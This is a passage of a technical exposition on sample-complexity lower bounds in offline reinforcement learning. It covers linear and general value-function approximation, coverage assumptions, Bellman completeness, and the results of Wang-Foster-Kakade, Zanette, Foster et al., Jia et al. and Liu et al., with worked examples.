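Here Q(s, a) is the action value, the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The learner knows the feature vector φ(s, a) but not θ, a vector of d weights. The weights depend on the policy and, in finite-horizon problems, on the step. Realizability is the assumption that the true action values are linear in the features. It may cover only one policy, such as an optimal one, or every policy.

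If the model is right, the learner has to find only d weights per step, however many states there are. We might then hope that the amount of data needed depends on d and H but not on S.

### Data that cover every direction

A log can determine the weights only if its feature vectors point in enough different directions. If age and dose always rise together in a hospital's records, nobody can tell their effects apart. The usual measure of this is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix

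Λ = E[φφᵀ],

where the average runs over the data. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀΛu is the average squared length of the feature vectors along u. The smallest eigenvalue is this average in the direction that the data cover worst. Papers usually scale feature vectors to a length of at most 1. The d eigenvalues then add up to at most 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/d. A log reaches this maximum if, for example, it contains the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes equally often.

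Such a log is ideal when the horizon is one step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, least squares predicts the average reward of any state-action pair with a mean squared error of at most about d/n from n records, even for pairs that never appear in the log. With 20 features and 2,000 records, the typical error is at most about 0.1.

### Ten steps and twenty features

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that this guarantee does not survive a longer horizon. Their theorem grants the learner the maximum coverage of 1/d at every step, and linear values for every policy. Even so, there are MDPs in which estimating the value of a policy to within a constant error takes on the order of

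(d/2)^H

records. For d = 20 and H = 10, that is 10¹⁰.

With these numbers, the hard MDP has ten ordinary states and one hub at each step. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. A hub always leads to the next hub. Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where each gives a reward of +1 or −1 with an average of r₀. r₀ is 0 in one world and 0.00001 in the other.

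Each of the 20 ordinary state-action pairs at a step has its own coordinate in the feature vector. The hub's feature vector is the sum of the ten coordinates that belong to first actions, divided by √10 to keep its length at 1. Because values are linear in the features, the hub's value is the sum of ten equal values divided by √10, or √10 times the value of a single first action. That first action gives no reward and leads to the next hub, so its value equals the next hub's value. Values therefore grow by a factor of √10 with every step back towards the start, and the hubs' own rewards supply the increase.

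| Step | Value of a first action in an ordinary state | Value of the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The table shows the second world. In the first world, every value is 0. Every episode starts in the first hub, so every policy has value 0 or 1.

The log covers the 20 ordinary pairs equally at each step and never records a hub's reward. In the log, only the last step's rewards differ between the two worlds, so the learner has to tell an average of 0.00001 from an average of 0. Each last-step record contributes a KL divergence of about r₀²/2. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the learner needs at least 18 billion of these records to keep its error probability to 10% in each world.

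Adding a choice at the start turns this evaluation problem into one of finding a good policy. One action earns 0.5 and ends the episode, and the other leads to the first hub. A learner that cannot tell the two worlds apart has to guess, and in either world the wrong choice earns 0.5 less than the right one.

### How the error grows

Least-squares policy evaluation, the most direct method, starts by fitting the weights for the last step. It uses them to predict the next-state values needed to fit the weights for the step before, and continues backwards in this way. If the log has N records per step, each of the 20 ordinary pairs has N/20 of them, so the estimate for a pair in the last step is off by about √(20/N). The hub's estimate is the sum of ten such estimates divided by √10. Because their errors are independent, the error in the sum is about √10 times the error in one estimate, so the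 hub's estimate is also off by about √(20/N).

One step earlier, the errors no longer cancel, because all ten ordinary states lead to the same hub and so all ten estimates have the same error. Adding ten equal errors and dividing by √10 multiplies the error by √10, or about 3.2. This happens at each of the nine steps back to the start, so the error grows by a total factor of about 32,000. To bring the final error down to 0.5, the learner needs about 80 billion records per step.

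In general, the error grows by a factor of √(d/2) per step. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is exponential in the horizon, and the lower bound implies that no estimator can avoid this.

The noise can also come from the transitions. Wang and colleagues give a second MDP with fixed rewards in the last step only, where the learner has to detect a tiny bias in where an action leads. The data follow a behaviour policy's distribution, and their coverage is again 1/d. This result is weaker in that it assumes linear values only for the policy under evaluation. It also cannot apply to every policy, since the learner can always evaluate the behaviour policy itself from the log.

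### Two states and unlimited data

With discounting, the learner fails completely on an even simpler example. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) uses two states and one feature. State A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives reward r at every step forever. The feature is γ in state A and 1 in state B. The value of B is r/(1−γ) and the value of A is γ times that, so a single weight represents both exactly.

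The log contains only transitions from A to B. Its feature covariance is γ², or 0.98 for γ = 0.99, which is close to the maximum of 1. But r never appears in the log, so it cannot be estimated from any amount of this data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of A can be anything from 0 to 99.

Making d copies of the example extends it to d features, with a smallest eigenvalue of γ²/d. The example also extends to choosing actions if a second action in A leads to a third state with its own unknown reward, because the learner then cannot tell which action is better.

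The coverage here is slightly below the maximum of 1/d, and the shortfall affects how much data is needed. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) studies coverage between γ²/d and 1/d. At γ²/d, even unlimited data can be useless. At any higher coverage, up to and including 1/d, the paper's hard instance includes some records with a very weak signal, so the number of samples needed is finite but exponential in dγ².

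Finite-horizon and discounted results are usually similar, but Amortila and colleagues pointed out that here the number of samples required is exponential in the finite-horizon setting and infinite in the discounted one. They left open whether this reflects a real difference between the two settings.

### A better log would solve these problems

None of these examples establishes a gap between offline and online learning. The ten-step MDP has 110 states and 220 state-action pairs. If the records were sampled uniformly from these pairs, one in 110 on average would come from the first hub, where the reward is either 0 or 0.68 depending on the world. A log of 500 records would have only about a 1% chance of including none from that hub. The two-state example is easier because one record from B is enough to determine r.

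An online learner starts in the first hub and sees its reward in the first step of the first episode. This is a large advantage over an offline learner with the 18 billion records, but it arises because an adversary kept the hubs out of the log, much as the gate in front of the embedded bandits kept most episodes away from them. Even so, the examples show that a large smallest eigenvalue is the wrong standard of data quality for problems with more than one step, because it guarantees that the log covers every feature direction but not the states that matter.

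Online learners also do well under these assumptions in general, not only in this instance. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) gives an algorithm whose sample complexity is polynomial in d and H whenever every policy's value is linear, although it requires an impractical amount of computation. To show a gap between offline and online learning, a lower bound has to hold even for the best log that anyone could have chosen in advance.

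### The best dataset anyone could fix in advance

Zanette (2021), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves such a bound for an offline learner helped by an oracle. The oracle knows every MDP in the class and the learning algorithm, but not which MDP the learner faces. It chooses in advance either a set of state-action pairs or a set of policies to run. For every pair that this choice reaches, the learner receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had unlimited data on that pair. The bound therefore counts distinct query points instead of samples.

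Zanette's hard MDP has a start state, a middle state and an end state. At the start, a special action earns ½ and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a with d non-negative coordinates and length at most 1. The features are these d coordinates, plus one more for the special action.

An unknown vector w, also of length 1 and with positive coordinates, determines the effect of each action. Action a leads to the middle state with probability min(a·w/γ, 1) and otherwise to the end state. The middle state has the same actions, with the same effects.

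There are two worlds for each w. In the barren world, no action earns a reward. In the rewarding world, action a earns a·w − γ if this is positive and zero otherwise. The best policy there plays w at every step. It earns 1−γ each time and always returns to the middle state, for a discounted total of 1.

The optimal values are linear in both worlds. In the barren world, every vector has value 0. In the rewarding world, vector a has value a·w. If a·w is below γ, the action gives no immediate reward but reaches the middle state, whose discounted value is γ, with probability a·w/γ. If a·w is above γ, the action always reaches the middle state and gives an immediate reward of a·w − γ.

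The actions that earn a reward form a small spherical cap around w, with an angular radius of about 8 degrees for γ = 0.99. Outside this cap, the two worlds have the same rewards and transition probabilities. A learner whose dataset misses the cap has to guess whether to take the certain ½ or play on. Either mistake, playing on in the barren world or taking the ½ in the rewarding one, loses ½.

The helper must therefore choose queries so that at least one hits the cap, whatever w is. With two coordinates, each query covers about 16 degrees, so six queries are enough to cover the whole quarter circle. As the number of coordinates grows, the share of directions that one query covers shrinks exponentially.

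| Coordinates d, with γ = 0.99 | Least number of query points in a fixed dataset | Policies an online learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 209 | 6 |
| 11 | 630,000 | 12 |
| 21 | 280 billion | 22 |
| 31 | 10¹⁷ | 32 |

The offline figures come from the exact expression in Zanette's theorem. The main text of the paper also gives a simplified formula,

γ√d × (1/(2^2.5 (1−γ)))^((d−1)/2),

which comes to about 10¹³ for d = 21. The exponent 2.5 is a slip, as the proof in the appendix arrives at 3.5. With that correction the simplified formula gives about 10¹⁰, which is consistent with the exact figure of 280 billion.

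### How an online learner finds the cap

The online learner first plays d actions, each a vector of length γ along one coordinate axis. The i-th action leads to the middle state with probability equal to the i-th coordinate of w, so together these probabilities determine w. The learner then plays w. A reward of 1−γ means it is in the rewarding world, and 0 means it is in the barren one. This takes d+1 policies, each run for one step.

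An offline learner can calculate w from the same records and identify the single action it would need to try, but it can no longer try it. The helper could not have included that action in advance, because w differs between MDPs and can be learned only from the data.

Zanette's online learner also receives exact feedback but does not need it. With d = 21 and γ = 0.99, it could instead estimate the probabilities from ordinary episodes. If it plays each of the 21 actions 1,000 times, its estimate of w is typically off by at most 3 to 4 degrees, well inside the cap. About 21,000 episodes are therefore enough, while the offline learner fails even with unlimited data on billions of badly placed query points.

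### When the helper can query any state directly

Here, unlike in the combination lock, a fixed dataset must be exponentially large even with direct access to every state-action pair. Zanette proves a further bound for helpers who pick individual state-action pairs, and it holds even if the value of every policy is linear. For d = 21 and γ = 0.99, the helper needs at least about 6 × 10¹⁷ query points.

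In this version, every state except the start is a vector with a single available action. Outside two caps around w and −w, an action leads to its own projection onto w, lengthened by a factor of 1/γ, and earns no reward. Inside the caps, the process stays in the same state and earns a reward whose sign the learner must discover. A query outside the caps reveals the direction of w but not the sign of the reward.

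Data from whole episodes would reveal the answer, because the component of the state along w grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, so the process eventually reaches a cap on its own. If this component starts at 0.2 and γ is 0.99, reaching a cap takes about 160 steps.

An adaptive learner with a simulator can always solve problems of this kind. Zanette cites a 2020 result by Lattimore and colleagues for least-squares policy iteration, which repeatedly runs its current policy from chosen state-action pairs, measures the returns and improves the policy. When every policy's value is linear, the algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in d, 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε. It has to collect new data for each new policy, so no fixed dataset can replace the simulator.

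A similar bound holds for policy evaluation. If the learner learns which policy to evaluate only after the data have been collected, a fixed dataset again needs exponentially many query points, even though that policy's value is linear and the helper knows all the transitions beforehand.

### Extrapolation and bootstrapping

Zanette attributes the two kinds of lower bound to different causes. In the ten-step MDP, the cause is extrapolation, which means predicting values for state-action pairs unlike those in the log. Noisy records cause small errors in the learner's estimates, and these errors grow when the learner applies the estimates to the hubs. Exact feedback would remove the difficulty, because the learner could immediately tell which world it is in from the exact average reward in the last step. With noisy feedback, enough records of the same pairs still solve the problem.

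In Zanette's MDP there is no noise, and the cause is bootstrapping, which means calculating the value of one state from the value of the next. For a record with feature vector φ, reward r and next feature vector φ⁺, the value equation is φ·θ = r + γφ⁺·θ, or

(φ − γφ⁺) · θ = r.

The record therefore constrains θ in the direction φ − γφ⁺ instead of φ. Even when the vectors φ are perfectly spread, some direction may be orthogonal to all of these differences. In the two-state example, φ − γφ⁺ is γ − γ × 1 = 0, so the equation becomes 0 = 0 and any weight satisfies it.

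The same thing happens in Zanette's MDP. From a record outside the cap, the learner can infer only that the value of a is a·w times the value of the middle state. Together, these records determine the direction of the weights but not their length, which is 1 in the rewarding world and 0 in the barren one. More data on the same pairs only repeats the same equations.

A cap exists because of discounting. The next feature vector has length at most 1, so γφ⁺ has length at most γ and cannot cancel a component of φ larger than γ. Records with a·w above γ must therefore carry some information about w's direction. As γ approaches 1, this region shrinks and the helper needs more queries to find it.

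Standard methods for choosing informative data do not account for this cancellation. Optimal experimental design, which picks measurements to determine all weights as precisely as possible, uses at most d(d+1)/2 distinct points. For d = 21 that is 231 points, and the learner still has to guess no matter how many times each point is repeated.

### Why the infinite horizon matters

The difficulty disappears with a finite horizon and exact feedback. No state follows the last step, so an action's value there is its reward. The helper picks d pairs whose features span all directions, and the learner solves d equations for the last step's weights. It can then calculate the exact values of the states reached from the step before, solve for that step's weights, and repeat this back to the first step. This takes dH query points, or 200 for 20 features and ten steps.

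The finite-horizon method can't be applied to Zanette's MDP by cutting the discounted problem off after a few hundred steps, when later rewards hardly count, because the shortened problem's values are no longer linear. With one step left, the value of an action is its immediate reward, which is zero outside the cap and positive inside it, and no linear function of the coordinates has that shape. The method requires linear values at every step, but the discounted assumption only requires them for the infinite sum.

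This gives one answer to the question that Amortila and colleagues left open. Zanette describes the difference as an exponential separation between finite and infinite horizons, and the separation holds under exact feedback. It also limits the theorem's relevance to applications, because treatments, games and machine shifts usually end after a known number of steps. If values are linear at each of those steps, only extrapolation error can cause exponential growth.

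Online learning can still be hard when the optimal value is linear. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) show in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that finding a good policy can take exponentially many samples, even for an adaptive learner with a simulator. Wang, Wang and Kakade prove in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that an online learner can need exponentially many samples even when the best action beats the others by a constant margin, although a learner with a simulator then needs only polynomially many. In Zanette's class, an adaptive learner can use the transitions to find the missing information directly. A class without such transitions might show no gap between online and offline learning.

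### Assumptions that make offline learning feasible

Wang and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid the exponential growth in their setting. One is to require that the states following the logged ones have features similar to those in the log. If the squared error can grow by at most a factor C_h at step h, the final error depends on the product of these factors, so the factors have to be close to 1, whereas in the ten-step MDP they are about 10.

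The other is Bellman completeness, which requires that one step of value backup turns every linear function, even one that is wrong about the values, into another linear function. The hubs violate this. If the learner's guess for the next hub's value is v, the backup assigns v to each first action and v plus a reward to the current hub. A linear function would have to assign √10 × v to the current hub, which equals v plus the reward only when the guess is correct. With completeness and well-spread features, least-squares evaluation needs only polynomially many records.

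In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are themselves linear in the features, which is a stronger condition than completeness. Che explains that a pessimistic algorithm in this setting needs data that covers only one good policy. The features can still represent the backup target after the algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which completeness alone does not ensure.

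Data from whole episodes can replace the completeness assumption if coverage is good enough. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk and Weisz (2024) assume finite-horizon problems with linear values for every policy and a bounded all-policy concentrability C. They prove that a polynomial number of whole episodes is enough, regardless of the number of states. Che gives the requirement as about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² episodes. The method is not computationally efficient.

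Their proof builds on an observation from Weisz's online result. These problems differ from linear MDPs because they have states where all actions have almost the same value under any policy. A learner that skips over these states by following a fixed rule until it leaves them faces a linear MDP. The hubs are such states. An episode that passes through them shows the total reward collected on the way, which a learner can use instead of an estimate of the hub's value. Individual transitions end at the hub, so a learner that has only transitions must predict the remaining reward.

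All-policy concentrability is a demanding condition, and Wang and colleagues' log fails it completely because it contains no hub. It is not known whether whole episodes that cover only one good policy would be enough when every policy's value is linear. In 2025, Che knew of no result on this combination but suspected that the same use of multi-step returns would work.

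## General value functions: good coverage and a correct function class are not enough

All-policy concentrability rules out logs that lack important states, as the logs in the linear examples did. Suppose a learner has a log that meets this condition and a class F of candidate value functions, such as all the functions a certain neural network can represent. Suppose also that F contains the optimal value function (realizability). In supervised learning, the number of records needed would then grow with log |F| rather than with the number of possible inputs.

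Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, conjectured that these two assumptions are not enough for offline reinforcement learning. Every guarantee they knew of also assumed something stronger about F, usually Bellman completeness. They could not prove that a stronger assumption was necessary, but they showed that two general approaches to proving this would fail.

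### One next state per record

The optimal value function assigns each state-action pair its reward plus the average value of the next state. A natural way to learn it is to pick the function in F that minimizes the squared error in this equation on the log. However, each record contains only one next state, which doesn't reveal the average value over all possible next states.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0. The correct function values the action at ½, which differs by ½ from the value of the next state in every record of that action. A function that wrongly values both next states at ½ has no error on these records. It has errors on records that start from the next states, but if the log contains few of those, the wrong function fits better overall.

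Two independent next states from the same state-action pair would solve this problem, because the product of the two errors averages zero for the correct function. Chen and Jiang note that realizability is then the only assumption needed about F. A simulator can supply both next states, but a log from a very large state space rarely contains the same state twice.

Completeness offers a way around this. For each candidate f, the learner fits a second function that predicts the reward plus f's value of the next state. The error left over after this fit estimates how much of f's error is due to chance, and the learner subtracts it. This works if the learner's class contains the right predictor for every f, which is what completeness guarantees. With completeness and an all-policy concentrability of C, Chen and Jiang prove that about

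C log |F|/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

records are enough to come within ε of the optimum, where ε is a fraction of the largest possible return.

Completeness is harder to ensure than realizability, because adding a function to F can break completeness but not realizability. A practitioner who suspects that a network is too small to satisfy realizability can therefore use a larger one. Using a larger network is not a reliable way to achieve completeness.

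### Decoy states in the log

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They use discounted MDPs but note that three steps are enough, and the three-step version is easier to follow.

At the start, the learner chooses between a safe action worth 3/8 and a gamble. The gamble leads to one of many intermediate states. From there, the episode moves by chance to a final state X, Y or Z, whatever the learner does. X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives nothing.

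The gamble can lead only to a hidden subset of the intermediate states, which Foster and colleagues call planted states. The remaining intermediate states are decoys that no policy can reach. Planted states lead to X or Y, and decoys lead to Z or Y. The adversary chooses which states are planted and picks one of two worlds.

| | Low world | High world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
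| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that a decoy leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Best first action | Safe | Gamble |

Each planted state appears in the log as often as each decoy. In both worlds, a record from a random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/8, to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2, so the learner cannot use these frequencies to tell which world it is in. The reward at Z differs between the worlds, but the log contains no records that start from Z. No policy can reach Z, so the log still satisfies the coverage assumption, with an all-policy concentrability of only 16.

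The function class does not help either. Planted states and decoys have the same value, so F needs only two functions, one for each world, and neither distinguishes planted states from decoys. Since the learner's actions have no effect after the start, these two functions also give the correct values for every policy. A class of possible MDPs would need a separate member for every planted subset, so the logarithm of its size would grow in proportion to the number of states. This is why the result does not contradict another theorem of Chen and Jiang, under which realizability is enough when the learner has a class containing the true MDP.

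The learner can make progress only when a state appears more than once. If one record shows the gamble leading to a state, the learner knows that state is planted. A second record that starts from the same state shows whether a planted state led to X. A log of n records contains about n²/(32S) such pairs of records, so with a million states the first pair appears after about 5,700 records. Distinguishing a probability of 1/4 from 1/2 with 5% error takes about 40 pairs, or roughly 36,000 records.

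Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm fails with fewer than about S^(1/3)/20 records. The pair-counting argument shows that order √S records are enough for this family, so the true requirement lies between the two rates. The constant is very loose, so for a million states the bound is only five records. But the bound grows without limit as the number of states S increases. If 100 yes-or-no attributes describe a state, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the bound is about 540 million records.

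Regardless of the number of states, an online learner takes the gamble about 40 times and counts how often it reaches X. The gap between offline and online learning can therefore be arbitrarily large even with a fixed horizon, two actions and two candidate functions. The same is true with two linear features, because the two functions can serve as the features. Zanette's bound for linear features grew exponentially only as the number of features increased.

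Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. If the log left out the decoys, every intermediate state in it would be a planted one, and the learner could estimate the probability of reaching X directly. Coverage assumptions set a minimum for how often useful states appear, but they do not limit how many irrelevant states the log also contains.

Three stronger assumptions rule out this family:

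- Completeness fails because one step of backup can separate planted states from decoys. If we apply the high world's transitions to the low world's function, planted states get 1/2 and decoys get 1/6. F would therefore need a function for every possible planted subset.
- A coverage condition that Xie and Jiang introduced in 2021, pushforward concentrability, requires the log to cover every state that can follow any other state, reachable or not. The log would then have to include Z. Under this condition, realizability is enough.
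- With deterministic transitions, each record shows exactly what an action does, so realizability and all-policy concentrability are enough.

### When a policy could have produced the data

A log that contains unreachable states is rather artificial, so Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem in which policies generate the data. If policies can reach the decoys, they can also reach Z, and the log would normally include Z's reward.

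Their solution is to stack many layers of planted states and decoys. The gamble enters each layer half as often as the one before. Decoys lead to the planted states of the next layer, and only the decoys in the last layer lead to Z. With 20 layers, every policy reaches Z only about once in a million episodes. The log can then contain Z just as rarely without violating the coverage assumption. The number of records needed is at least of order

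min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) },

where C is the limit on all-policy concentrability. The requirement can therefore grow exponentially with the coverage coefficient, whereas in MDPs with few states it grows only in proportion. The exponent is small, however. C has to reach 640 before the middle term is about a million.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that even these data are unnatural. The data come only from the first two steps of an episode, and the lower-bound argument depends on leaving out everything after that. With discounting, two steps can satisfy the coverage assumption because it counts visits at all steps together, but with a fixed horizon the data must cover each step separately.

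### Whole episodes instead of separate transitions

Most real logs record whole episodes. In the three-step MDP, this makes the problem easy. An episode that begins with the gamble also shows whether it ended in X, so about 40 such episodes are enough. Foster and colleagues left open whether whole episodes always help this much.

Jia and colleagues show that good coverage and a correct function class F are not enough, at least for estimating the value of a given target policy. When states rarely repeat, a learner cannot tell two states apart if every function in F gives them the same values, so it can only pool their data. The amount of data needed then depends on coverage in the model that results from pooling such states, and this coverage can be much worse than in the real MDP.

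The example has three states at each step. The target policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays. The behaviour policy nearly always takes a different action, which keeps an episode in state 1 or 2 with probability one half and otherwise moves it to state 3. States 1 and 2 look the same to the learner, and most of their pooled records come from state 1. When the target action appears in these records, it usually leads from state 1 to state 2, so the episode seems to the learner to stay in the same state.

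The pooled model therefore predicts that the target policy stays in states 1 and 2 for a long time. With a horizon of 40, it assigns a probability of at least 11% to the policy still being there at step 20, but the true probability is zero. Fewer than one in a million logged episodes are in those states at that step, so the log contains almost no evidence about the rewards that matter in the pooled model. All-policy concentrability grows only polynomially with H in the real MDP but exponentially in the pooled model.

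A learner could still tell states 1 and 2 apart from whole episodes, because two target actions in a row lead to state 3. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues repeat each step K times. In each repetition except the last, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the log's distribution for that step. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2. With K = 11, it draws a fresh state at least once in 99.9% of cases, which breaks the link between what came before and after. Whole episodes then give the learner little more information than separate transitions. The target policy never chooses a fresh draw, so its value does not change, and the coverage coefficient at most doubles.

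Estimating the target policy's value to a precision of order 1/H can require 2^Ω(H) episodes, even with two actions and two candidate functions. Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs an amount of data polynomial in H, log |F|, 1/ε and the pooled coverage coefficient, so this coefficient largely determines how hard evaluation is.

This result is compatible with the positive result of Tkachuk and Weisz for linear features, which also relies on whole episodes and all-policy concentrability. The main difference is that Tkachuk and Weisz require the values of all memoryless policies to be linear in the features, whereas Jia and colleagues require only that F contain the target policy's value.

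| Work | Values that F contains | Data | Task | Is a polynomial amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Every policy's | Separate transitions | Find a good policy | No |
| Jia and colleagues | The target policy's | Whole episodes | Evaluate the target policy | No |
| Tkachuk and Weisz | Every policy's, linear in known features | Whole episodes | Find a good policy | Yes |

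The three-step MDP with decoys has linear values for every policy, so its negative result and the positive one differ only in the data format. The algorithm of Tkachuk and Weisz skips states where the choice of action hardly matters. These states are not known in advance, so the algorithm considers every skipping rule that roughly Hd² numbers can describe, where d is the number of features. It discards rules that leave the value estimates too uncertain given the data, then picks the remaining rule that gives the highest estimated value. The theorem assumes that a single behaviour policy generated all the episodes, so it does not directly apply to data pooled from hospitals with different practices.

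### Completeness without full coverage

All-policy concentrability is a lot to ask of a real log. In MDPs with few states, a pessimistic learner needs only a small C*, so the log has to cover just one optimal policy. One might expect the same to hold for general function classes if F is complete. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that it does not. Even if F contains the optimal value function, F is complete and C* is of order 1, a learner can need on the order of

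(1/ε) × min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

records. Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats the second best in any state, and the adversary can make it as small as it likes.

In the hard MDP, the learner first chooses between two actions, u and v. One leads to a random state in group A and the other to a random state in group B. The groups are equally large and together contain almost all the states. Every state in group A leads to final state A, and every state in group B to final state B. There the learner makes a last choice between x, y and z. The adversary decides whether u or v leads to group B, and whether x or y is the harmful action at the end. This gives four families of MDPs, each containing every way of dividing the states into two equal groups.

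| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state A, if y is harmful | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Final state A, if x is harmful | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Final state B, if y is harmful | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Final state B, if x is harmful | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The first action also gives a random reward, which is 1 with probability ½ if the action leads to group A and 1 with probability ½ + Δ if it leads to group B. The optimal policy therefore goes to group B and finishes with z, for an expected total reward of 3/2 + Δ.

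The behaviour policy picks u and v equally often and always finishes with z. It covers the optimal policy well, with C* at most 2. But the log never contains x or y, so the learner cannot tell which of the two is harmful, and it should therefore finish with z everywhere. Group B then yields 3/2 + Δ in total and group A only 1/2, so the learner's return depends on whether it picks the action, u or v, that leads to group B.

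The learner cannot tell from the function class F which group a state belongs to, because both groups are worth exactly 1 with the best last action. F needs only four candidate functions, one for each combination of the adversary's two decisions. If F also had to contain the value function of the policy that always finishes with z, the learner could identify the groups, because that function is 0 on group A and 1 on group B.

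### Two ways to find the right first action

The learner can compare the rewards of u and v. This comparison is a two-armed bandit problem with success rates of ½ and ½ + Δ, so it takes on the order of 1/Δ² records.

Alternatively, the learner can look for a state that appears in two different records. One record may show that u led to state 4,711 without showing which group that state belongs to. Another may show that state 4,711 leads to final state B. Together they prove that u leads to group B, so one such match is enough. Until a state repeats, the learner cannot connect the records of first actions to the records of group states.

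With a million states, 1,000 records of each kind contain one match on average, and 2,000 of each contain four. This is the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once the number of people reaches about the square root of the number of days.

For S = 10⁶ and Δ = 0.01, √S is 1,000 and 1/Δ² is 10,000, so matching states takes fewer records. To make the requirement depend on ε, Liu and colleagues let an episode enter this MDP only with probability 4ε, and otherwise send it through states with no rewards and no choices. This reduces the expected reward lost to mistakes but makes useful records rarer. For ε = 0.1, the formula √S/ε gives 10,000 records. With the constants in the proof, however, the guaranteed minimum is about 240 records per step.

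The table gives the formula's value for ε = 0.1.

| Number of states | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |

In an ordinary bandit, a tiny gap Δ between two arms does no harm, because a learner that cannot tell them apart loses only Δ by picking the wrong one. Here, a learner that picks the wrong first action loses 1 + Δ, because the log does not contain information about which last action to take in final state A. If the learner knew that action, it would lose only Δ.

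An online learner needs only one episode that enters this MDP, since it can take u and see which final state follows. A log of whole episodes would reveal the same thing, so Liu and colleagues adapt the repetition method of Jia and colleagues by adding many layers of group states. In each added layer, one action stays in the same group and the other moves to a random state from either group, with a penalty of 2. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. With a horizon of 20, only about one episode in 65,000 avoids mixing the groups and so reliably shows where its first action led.

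The lower bound for whole episodes is

(1/ε) × min{ 2^H, √S, 1/Δ² },

divided by a polynomial in H. Whole episodes are therefore not enough to find a good policy when the log covers only an optimal one. Jia and colleagues had left open whether they are enough when the log covers every policy and F contains only the optimal value function, and this bound does not settle that case.

### Knowing the values and still not knowing what to do

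In this MDP, the learner can know the optimal value function almost perfectly and still choose badly, because the candidate values for the first action differ only by Δ but lead to opposite choices. Liu and colleagues therefore split the difficulty of offline learning into estimation error and decision complexity. Estimation error measures how far functions still plausible given the data can be from satisfying the true MDP's value equation. Decision complexity measures how much a learner can still lose when it has to pick one policy for all the MDPs consistent with these functions.

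Decision complexity is the value of a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly at random, and an adversary picks an MDP M whose optimal value function is among the plausible ones. The learner's loss is

(shortfall in M) − λ × (misfit of M).

The misfit is the largest squared amount by which any plausible function violates M's value equation, on average along M's optimal policy. λ is a positive number that sets how heavily misfit counts. For the learner's final policy,

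shortfall ≤ decision complexity + λ × estimation error,

where the estimation error is the misfit of the true MDP.

In the hard MDP, a learner that doesn't know the right first action can do no better than toss a coin, which loses about ½ in either case. The plausible functions differ by Δ, so the misfit is Δ². For λ times the misfit to cancel the loss of ½, λ must be about 1/(2Δ²), or 5,000 for Δ = 0.01. The estimation error is also multiplied by λ and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1/(Δ²ε) records. This agrees with the lower bound when the number of states is very large.

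This analysis also shows a weakness in a common form of pessimism, which selects the plausible value function with the lowest optimal value and then follows it. Suppose one state has three actions, x, y and z, and two value functions are plausible. One gives x a value of 1 and y a value of 0, and the other gives the reverse. Both give z a value of 0.99. The common method will choose x or y, and it may lose 1. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues compares policies instead of functions, so it chooses z and loses at most 0.01. The hard MDP has no such safe compromise between u and v.

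Several additional assumptions make learning possible again:

- **Value gaps:** the best action in every state beats the others by a margin that is not too small, which limits decision complexity.
- **Regularization:** the objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which also limits decision complexity.
- **Density-ratio realizability:** the learner has a second class containing the ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the data distribution, which limits estimation error.
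- **Completeness with full coverage:** the log covers every policy, so the guarantee of Chen and Jiang applies without a value gap.

When the log covers only an optimal policy, the learner needs an assumption to limit each part of the difficulty. Completeness limits estimation error even under this weaker coverage, so it works when combined with a value gap or regularization. If F is linear, however, completeness and coverage of an optimal policy are enough on their own, according to a 2024 result by Golowich and Moitra that Liu and colleagues cite.

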